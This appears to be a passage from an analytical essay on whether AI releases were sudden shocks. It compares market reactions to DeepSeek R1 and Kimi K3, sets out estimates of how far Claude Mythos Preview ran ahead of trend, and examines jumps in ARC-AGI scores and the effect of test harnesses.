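Investors had good reasons to be calmer, since they had been expecting DeepSeek to release a successor and had watched spending on chips grow for more than a year after R1. One day's closing value can't rule out a small effect, because Nvidia might have risen further without V4-Pro. But if low-cost Chinese models reliably lowered chip companies' share prices, this release would have been an obvious time for them to fall.

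Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, and Moonshot planned to publish them. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and ranked third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Its price was much closer to its rivals' than R1's had been. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to do the same work, so the price per token flattered it. Taboga prefers to compare the cost of running the whole set of tests in the index:

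| Model | Cost of running the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 was neither a capability shock nor a cost shock. It was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol but less than half as fast. Two slightly weaker models cost less than a third as much to run, and one of them, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, was also Chinese.

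### Comparing the two market reactions

To measure what an event did to a share price, economists usually run an event study. They estimate what the share would have returned without the event, normally from its past relationship with the whole market, and subtract that from the actual return:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here *R* is the share's return, *Rₘ* is the market's, and α and β come from an earlier, quiet period. A share with a β of 2 tends to move twice as much as the market.

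Taboga does not make this adjustment. He reports the plain change in price from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, and says that the figures are descriptive and not estimates of what either release caused. His table covers these shares and indices:

| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
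| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
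| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as news about how much computation AI requires, which hurt the suppliers of computation. He reads K3 as news that one more company could sell a model close to the best at the going price. That hurt Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sell similar models and little else. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have large other businesses, and their shares barely fell.

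His explanation for the Chinese companies is persuasive. Zhipu AI had the best-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived, and it lost a third of its value in two days. But the contrast with 2025 is weaker than it appears, because the table has no 2025 figures for Zhipu AI or MiniMax. R1 might have hurt specialised Chinese laboratories just as much if investors had been able to trade their shares.

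The explanation also doesn't account for all the stock declines in July 2026. If investors learned nothing new about chip demand from K3, semiconductor stocks should not have fallen by around 6%. Alphabet and Meta have the kind of surrounding businesses that should have protected them, yet both fell further than Nvidia.

Other news, which Taboga warns about, probably explains much of this. Companies were reporting their earnings in both windows. In July 2026 investors were also marking down semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga points out that K3 could even have caused more than the total fall, since other news could have been pushing prices up and hiding part of its effect. Journalists were less careful, and one article he cites, from the website TechTimes, has a headline in which K3 "wipes $3.3 trillion from chip stocks".

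The R1 window also covers only one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, while the K3 window covers two. Taboga chose the R1 window knowing that prices had fallen, as he more or less admits when he calls the boundaries somewhat arbitrary. An analyst who had decided in advance to study the first four trading days after R1's release would have found Nvidia up by a few per cent. The prices for Anthropic and OpenAI come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, so they deserve little weight.

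The two cases differ after a rough adjustment for the market's movement. If Nvidia's β was about 2, the market's 1.5% fall accounts for 3 percentage points of Nvidia's fall in each window. That leaves an abnormal return of −14% for R1 and −1.6% for K3. The R1 figure probably understates Nvidia's abnormal fall, because Nvidia made up 6 or 7% of the S&P 500 and caused most of the index's decline that day. The K3 figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

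### How often Nvidia moves by 5%

Nvidia's shares are volatile enough that a fall of 4.6% over two days needs no special explanation. In 2024 they rose or fell by at least 5% on roughly twenty trading days, about one in twelve. They fell 9.5% on 3 September 2024, when investors were worried about the American economy, and 8.5% on 27 February 2025, the day after the company reported strong earnings. President Trump's suspension of some of his tariffs raised them almost 19% on 9 April 2025, a bigger move than the one DeepSeek caused. They moved by about 5% again in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to any Chinese model.

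If Nvidia's daily returns have a standard deviation of 3%, its fall on 27 January 2025 was between five and six standard deviations, far outside the ordinary range. The standard deviation over two days would be about 4.2%, so the two-day fall after K3 was barely more than one standard deviation.

Frequent large moves in Nvidia's share price also make it easy to mistake a coincidence for a Sputnik moment. If AI companies make thirty widely noticed releases a year, and Nvidia moves by 5% or more on one day in twelve, two or three of those releases will coincide with such a move by chance. About half of those moves will be falls, which journalists could wrongly attribute to the new model.

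## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: how far ahead of trend was it?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Almost nobody outside the company could test it, whereas anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 and check DeepSeek's claims. Outsiders had to judge Mythos Preview from what Anthropic and a few testers published, and their estimates of how far it was ahead of trend range from less than one month to seven months.

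### The announcement and the official response

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out who could use the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use it to find and repair flaws in their own programs. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

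The system card, a document of test results that Anthropic published with the model, describes it as a larger jump than most earlier releases. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The public had some notice too, because a draft of the announcement leaked in late March. On 9 June Anthropic released a successor as Claude Mythos 5 for approved security work and as Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, for everyone else.

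Financial officials reacted within days of the April announcement. Bloomberg reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called the heads of large American banks to Washington to discuss the model. The Bank of Canada talked to Canadian lenders about it, and British regulators consulted the country's cyber-security agency. According to Reuters, supervisors at the European Central Bank planned to question the banks they oversee. Finance ministers discussed the model at the International Monetary Fund's meetings later that month, and Canada's minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the BBC that it deserved the attention of every finance minister.

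This was an expectation shock among a small group of powerful people, most of whom had no way to test the claim that had alarmed them. Their concern was still reasonable, because banks run a lot of old software that they can't fix quickly, and trouble at one bank can spread to others. But the meetings are evidence of what officials feared and don't help to measure the model. At the other extreme, some sceptics said that Anthropic had made Mythos up, a position the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocks in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026).

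### Estimates of general ability

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its next model after Mythos Preview, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, a lead of about 5.1 months.

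Anthropic gave no interval for this lead, but in June its system card for Mythos 5 listed a score of 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Applying that uncertainty to the 5.8-point lead turns five months into a range of about three to nine. The score's interval is wide because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model, and only hard ones help determine its score. The three-to-nine-month range also leaves out uncertainty about the trend line.

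A month after the announcement, *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, gave a much smaller figure. It used Anthropic's published benchmark scores and Epoch AI's public code to estimate that Mythos Preview would have scored 160.4 on the original index, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed benchmark and adding some others raised the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5. Converting directly from Anthropic's scale to Epoch AI's gave a lead of 1.6 months.

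Leads this small are within the usual scatter of about four months around Epoch AI's trend line, so the Point Estimate figures are not enough to distinguish Mythos Preview from a routine record.

Most of the gap between the estimate of five months and the estimate of one or two comes from which models each trend line includes. Anthropic's line includes only Claude models, while Epoch AI's includes the best models from any developer. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, put the Claude scores on the public scale and concluded that Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead of it. A company that catches up with its rivals can rise far above its own trend without advancing the frontier much.

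Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Zvi thinks it is, but prefers to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. He argues that those models did worse on the index than their practical usefulness suggested, and that Mythos should share their weaknesses, so it is notable that Mythos no longer lags. I think both comparisons are sound, for different questions. The Claude-only trend is better for predicting Anthropic's next model. The trend for the whole field is more useful to a bank regulator, who cares what the best available model can do regardless of who makes it. Mythos Preview was only slightly early on that trend.

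The lead can be even larger, depending on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which Point Estimate puts ten months ahead of trend. But OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems in February and found material defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If no model can solve those fairly, the highest fair score is 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the defective problems. It may have memorised some answers, although Anthropic denies that memorisation explains most of the improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set meant to avoid these faults, the lead was about three months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, it was a little over one month, and on a test of using ordinary computer programs there was no lead.

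### Estimates of cyber ability

Mythos Preview was famous for its cyber skills, and here the published estimates disagree far more. Point Estimate used tests by Microsoft and by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, along with CyberGym, a public benchmark built from old software flaws. For each test with enough history, it fitted a trend to the record scores from before Mythos Preview:

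$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bt$$

Here *p* is the score as a fraction, *t* is the date, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. The left-hand side keeps growing as *p* approaches 100%, which allows for the last few points on a test usually being the hardest. Point Estimate refitted each trend many times to see how far the answer moved, and took the median across the tests. Mythos Preview came out 0.75 months ahead of trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, came out 1.36 months ahead.

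In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of Epoch's index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. It found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

| Estimate | Measure | Trend line | Months ahead | Range |
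|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Anthropic's own index | Claude models only | 5.1 | None published |
| Point Estimate, May | Public index, reconstructed | All developers | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Point Estimate, May | Same index, adjusted benchmarks | All developers | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Point Estimate, May | Pooled cyber tests | All developers | 0.75 | 90th percentile 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, June | Cyber index | All developers | 7 | 3 to 13 |

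The ranges of the two cyber estimates don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A better explanation is that the two analyses partly measured different models. Anthropic gave some testers an early version of Mythos Preview and gave its Glasswing partners a much stronger one in April. According to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, so people who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal were right about the version they had data on. Microsoft's published result is for the early version. In May, Point Estimate reported that no model had finished AISI's harder simulated network attack. The April version later finished it in three out of ten attempts.

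The other main reason is saturation. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which Point Estimate treated as its strongest evidence against a big jump. But Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the test's real ceiling, since some of the problem descriptions are too vague to solve. The difference between the two models could be small or large, depending on where that ceiling is. If it is 100%, Mythos Preview's odds of solving a problem are only 9% better than GPT-5.5's. If it is 85%, to take a hypothetical figure, the models have solved 97.8% and 96.2% of the solvable problems, and Mythos Preview's odds of solving one are about 70% better.

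Newer and harder benchmarks appeared between the two analyses, and they account for much of the lead that Epoch AI found. They also changed the mix of skills being measured. Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, while Microsoft's test measures how well it detects attacks. A model that is especially good at building attacks will stand out less as detection gets more weight.

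I put more weight on Epoch AI's estimate, because it was based on the version that partners received and on tests that could distinguish between strong models. But its interval is ten months wide, one of the benchmarks behind the jump is Anthropic's own, and the index barely accounts for cost. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so a buyer with a fixed budget could have made many more attempts with GPT-5.5.

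All of the estimates also date Mythos Preview from its announcement, whereas they mostly date other models from when the public could use them. Fable 5 went on general sale nine weeks after the announcement, and using that date would shorten each lead by about two months. Anthropic's figure would fall from five months to three and Epoch AI's from seven to five, while the Point Estimate figures would fall to zero or below. The announcement date is fairer for judging when the technology existed, but the later date is probably more useful to people worried about criminals buying access.

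### Flaws found in real software

Epoch AI also counted publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly fifty partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

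But people find more flaws when more of them are looking. The partners had up to $100 million of free usage and a strong reason to look hard, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. A fair test would give an older model the same code and the same budget, and nobody has published one on this scale. We therefore can't tell how much of the spike in recorded flaws came from a better model and how much from a bigger effort. AlphaGo's hardware caused the same difficulty in Go.

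Partners' accounts are mixed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported doing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, though it credited OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result shows that older models were useful, but not that they would have found the same flaws.

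The least favorable report came from the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. The maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. There may have been almost nothing left to find, which would make curl another saturated benchmark. Still, the result suggests that where people had used the earlier tools, those tools had already caught most of what Mythos Preview could find.

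Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws. It considers the model's advantage in finding them uncertain, and probably a matter of fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. That could still have large effects, because checking a reported flaw takes an expert's time, and maintainers can repair much more when most of the reports they get are real.

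### One jump or a faster trend?

If Mythos Preview was a single step up, it put capabilities a few months ahead of the old trend. A lasting increase in the rate of progress would matter far more, because the gap would keep growing. The fitted lines in Anthropic's April system card bent upward, but the company said it didn't know whether the new slope would last.

We can mostly answer the question from later models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was weaker than Mythos Preview. It was about one point above the old line, or less than a month ahead. But it came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have sped up its development much. Opus 4.8 also landed on the old line, and it is more informative because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for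 three months by 28 May, the date of the Opus 4.8 system card (Anthropic, 2026).

Mythos 5 is a better test still, since it belongs to the same class of model. It scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index, nine weeks after Mythos Preview and 2.4 points above it. Over nine weeks, the old trend and the two steeper slopes that Anthropic fitted in April would have added:

| Slope | Expected gain in nine weeks |
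|---|---|
| Old trend, 13.6 points a year | 2.3 points |
| Bend at Opus 4.5, 29 points a year | 5 points |
| Bend at Opus 4.6, 67 points a year | 12 points |

The actual gain matches the old trend almost exactly. The match is partly luck, because the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which is wide enough to include a gain of five points, though not twelve. Anthropic describes the old trend line as "simply shifted up" by the jump. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, though it couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

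The later evidence is thinner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September models, puts their score "right on its Mythos-era trend", though that trend is based on very few models. The public record up to September therefore favours a single jump, but it doesn't rule out that progress sped up later. METR's November assessment, which included unreleased models, did find faster progress at Anthropic.

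A trend can also speed up if AI systems start doing the research that improves them, the possibility that worries people most. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking this hadn't caused the jump. The people responsible for the main advance told the company they had made it without much help from AI, but Anthropic kept the details secret and admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that a twofold speed-up would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt estimates that the same fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which is much closer to twofold. Early claims that the model had made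 big discoveries by itself also proved overstated when the company checked them.

Anthropic had interests on both sides of this judgement. A twofold acceleration caused by AI would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy, but the company also gained from describing the model as a leap. It committed to its account before the results of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 came in, and those results fit that account.

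### Gradual progress that looks sudden

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI hacking ability improved continuously and looked sudden because of how people measured it. On Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises, the best score had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 100 that gains one point a year. Its score on a benchmark of tasks that require an IQ of 120 would stay at 0% for twenty years and then jump to 100%.

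One of Anthropic's tests behaved much like this. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), another of Zvi's reviews, gives the results of trying to exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser:

| Model | Partial success | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not given | 72% |

Partial successes doubled between the two Opus models while full successes hardly changed, so anyone watching only the right-hand column would have missed the progress. AISI's easier simulated attack shows the same pattern. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the average number of completed steps was only slightly ahead of trend.

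Zvi accepts the arithmetic but replies that sometimes only full success counts. An attacker who completes 28 of 32 steps may gain nothing. A steady rise in skill can therefore suddenly change what people can do with a model, and bankers and ministers have good reason to care about that change. This makes Mythos Preview a real capability shock for certain tasks, even if the underlying skill arrived only a few months ahead of trend.

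### Should a larger model be above the line?

Zvi also argues that the general score should not have surprised anyone who knew the model existed. Mythos is larger than any Opus or Sonnet, he writes, so it should gain from its size as well as from the passage of time. On this view, Anthropic's earlier trend line showed how fast models of roughly Opus size improve. Training a larger model added a fixed amount to the score, and later models of that size would improve at the same rate.

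Later models fit that description. The Opus models stayed on the old trend line, and Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. If size was the only difference, the step from Opus to Mythos added 4.8 points, the difference between Mythos Preview's lead over the trend and Opus 4.7's. That is about four months of progress.

Model size is still a weaker explanation than it first appears. Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which is consistent with a larger model, but companies don't set prices by size alone. The two models also differ in other ways, and Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to research by its staff.

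Larger models don't reliably land above the trend line, either. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at its release but was well below the trend for reasoning models. Developers have been training larger models for years, so a trend through the best models from all companies already includes the usual growth in size. A larger model should beat that trend only if the increase was unusually large or came unusually early. One rough outside guess for Mythos Preview's training compute, around 10<sup>27</sup> operations, is close to Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest models. If that guess is right, the model was an unusual step for Anthropic but not for the field, which is consistent with the gap between the two general estimates.

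Zvi concedes part of this, calling the renewed ability to increase size "effectively a trend break". Anthropic had to learn how to train a larger model usefully, and nobody outside the company could have predicted from a chart when it would succeed.

### What officials had been told

AISI had published its warnings four months before the announcement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It also reported that the best models were completing about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that during 2025 it had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. An update in May 2026 estimated a faster trend and showed the newest models above it.

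Officials could also have learned from an earlier spying campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a campaign against about thirty organisations. Zvi says the White House was warned and refused to believe the warning, though he doesn't say who gave it or when.

An official who extended the trend would have expected the cyber skills that Mythos Preview had in April 2026 to arrive months later. Epoch AI's central estimate from the trend is November 2026, with a 90% interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Banks take longer than any of these gaps to replace old software, so they needed to start preparing well before April 2026, whichever date they expected. Zvi suspects that the timing surprised even Anthropic's staff.

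In Ryan and Keeley's terms for Sputnik, governments had strategic warning that a model like this was coming, but public forecasts gave no tactical warning of the day. Some American officials probably had tactical warning as well, because by the time of the announcement Anthropic was already in what it called "ongoing discussions" with the US government about what Mythos Preview could do.

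## Jumps on a single benchmark: ARC-AGI from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead ranged from zero to ten months, depending on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a family of three puzzle benchmarks, has produced much larger jumps. On the newest, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September. But over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks, rose at close to its usual rate.

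### What the puzzles involve

The computer scientist François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, which the ARC Prize foundation now runs. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as filling in enclosed shapes, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, designed to defeat programs that simply try enormous numbers of rules. Untrained people have solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2.

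ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline for each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this baseline as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, from tests on about 500 members of the public. The scoring rules at the March release squared the ratio of the baseline to the program's count, so a program that took twice as many actions as the baseline earned a quarter of the marks.

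ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI showed an early version of its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it solved 75.7% of a set of 100 unpublished puzzles. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, so ARC Prize called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

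To get that score, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts it reached 87.5%, but the cost per puzzle rose from about $26 to $4,560, at prices that ARC Prize later revised. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each.

The comparison with GPT-4o makes the jump look bigger than it was, because OpenAI's o1-preview had already solved roughly a fifth of the puzzles in September 2024. Programs that searched through rules by brute force had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a large combination of entries to ARC Prize's competition scored 81% on a different hidden set. People were surprised that a general-purpose language model could do it. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on them.

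Even so, ARC Prize was probably right that nobody could have got this score by making GPT-4 bigger. GPT-4.5, the much larger conventional model that OpenAI released two months later, scored only about 10%. ARC Prize suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator, but called this speculation.

ARC Prize later explained that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the one demonstrated in December. At its medium setting, the released model solved only 53% of the puzzles. It scored 147.1 on the ECI, about a month ahead of the later trend line. If the December version was equally capable, o3 was about five months ahead when dated from its demonstration instead of its release.

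### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and in May 2025 the released version scored 3.0%. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro about 54% in December. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Between o3's release and early February, the ECI record rose by nine points, slightly less than expected from the trend over ten months.

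Developers had started quoting ARC-AGI-2 scores when they launched models, so they had a reason to train for the benchmark. While checking Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours the way ARC does, although the prompt had not mentioned this mapping. The model must have seen ARC puzzles in training. It could still have learned to solve new ones, but a score that rises because developers train on a type of puzzle is weaker evidence about tasks they haven't trained on.

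ARC-AGI-3 then repeated the pattern in less time. The table sets some models' scores beside their ECI values.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.16% |
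| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7% |

The April scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the ECI values come from Epoch AI's trend data. Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra lists its ECI as 167. Extending the trend line to 3 September gives about 165, so Astra was between one and two months ahead of the trend, well within the usual scatter. Artificial Analysis (2026) found even less of a break on its own broad index, where Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

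Someone watching only the last column in May would have seen almost no sign of the coming jump. The scores were too close to zero to rank the models sensibly, with Opus 4.7 below the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were released fifteen days apart and had similar ECI scores, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC-AGI-3 scores clearly reflect something that a general index mostly averages out, as well as some features of how ARC Prize runs the test.

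### Two scores on the same day

ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%, using different harnesses. A harness is the software between a model and a test. It gives the model the current state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work is sent back with each request. A language model retains nothing between requests, so without its earlier reasoning it has to work out the rules again and again in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

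The Standard harness is the same for every company. It lets a model write notes and carry them forward, but the model's private reasoning disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort in each:

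| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra kept its memory, reasoning before each move made little difference to its performance. Without that memory, it did much better with more reasoning, although it did better with none than with a little. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning writes more of its working into its notes, which are preserved.

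OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, the same model scored 38.3% while producing a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

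ARC Prize has the better argument about how to compare models. Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.16%, because all three scores come from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, so some of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

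The Standard harness may not be perfectly neutral either. The Decoder reports an unresolved disagreement over whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the difference in interfaces.

The 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra, since commercial products keep a model's reasoning. But it isn't good evidence that Astra was a leap. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness. This claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results because the vendor is describing its own product. But if it is true, a model from July could already get a nearly perfect score with the right software.

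Scores still differed between harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 4 December in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2% but was level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI, so the two kinds of measure still ranked the models differently.

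Small teams also made large jumps. In ARC Prize's annual competition, where programs have to run offline, the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the ARC-AGI-3 winner reached 72.56%. These teams built their systems specifically for the benchmarks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of general models.

### How steady progress produces a sudden score

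Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins everything. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

For 20 steps, raising *p* from 80% to 90% lifts *P* from 1% to 12%. At 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Now suppose that the error rate on each step halves every six months, which is about as steady as progress gets:

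| Months | Errors per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 6 | 20% | 1% |
| 12 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 5% | 36% |
| 24 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 30 | 1.25% | 78% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would see a year without progress and then a breakthrough. The length of the task determines when the breakthrough seems to come. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 77% of five-step tasks but fewer than 1% of hundred-step tasks.

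The same arithmetic helps explain why harnesses matter so much. To raise the overall success rate on a 20-step task from 13.3% to 38.3%, a harness only has to raise the success rate per step from about 90% to 95%, which better memory could plausibly do.

Real games are more forgiving than the formula, because a player can usually recover from a wrong move and lose only some efficiency. In the replays, ARC Prize also saw that the best models tended to fail completely or, once they understood how a game worked, to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI models to need many more actions than people even when they won. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This pattern looks more like Scott Alexander's imaginary test of tasks that all require the same IQ than like a long chain of small risks. If many of the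 games are about equally hard to understand, a model that gets slightly better at understanding games will suddenly win many of them.

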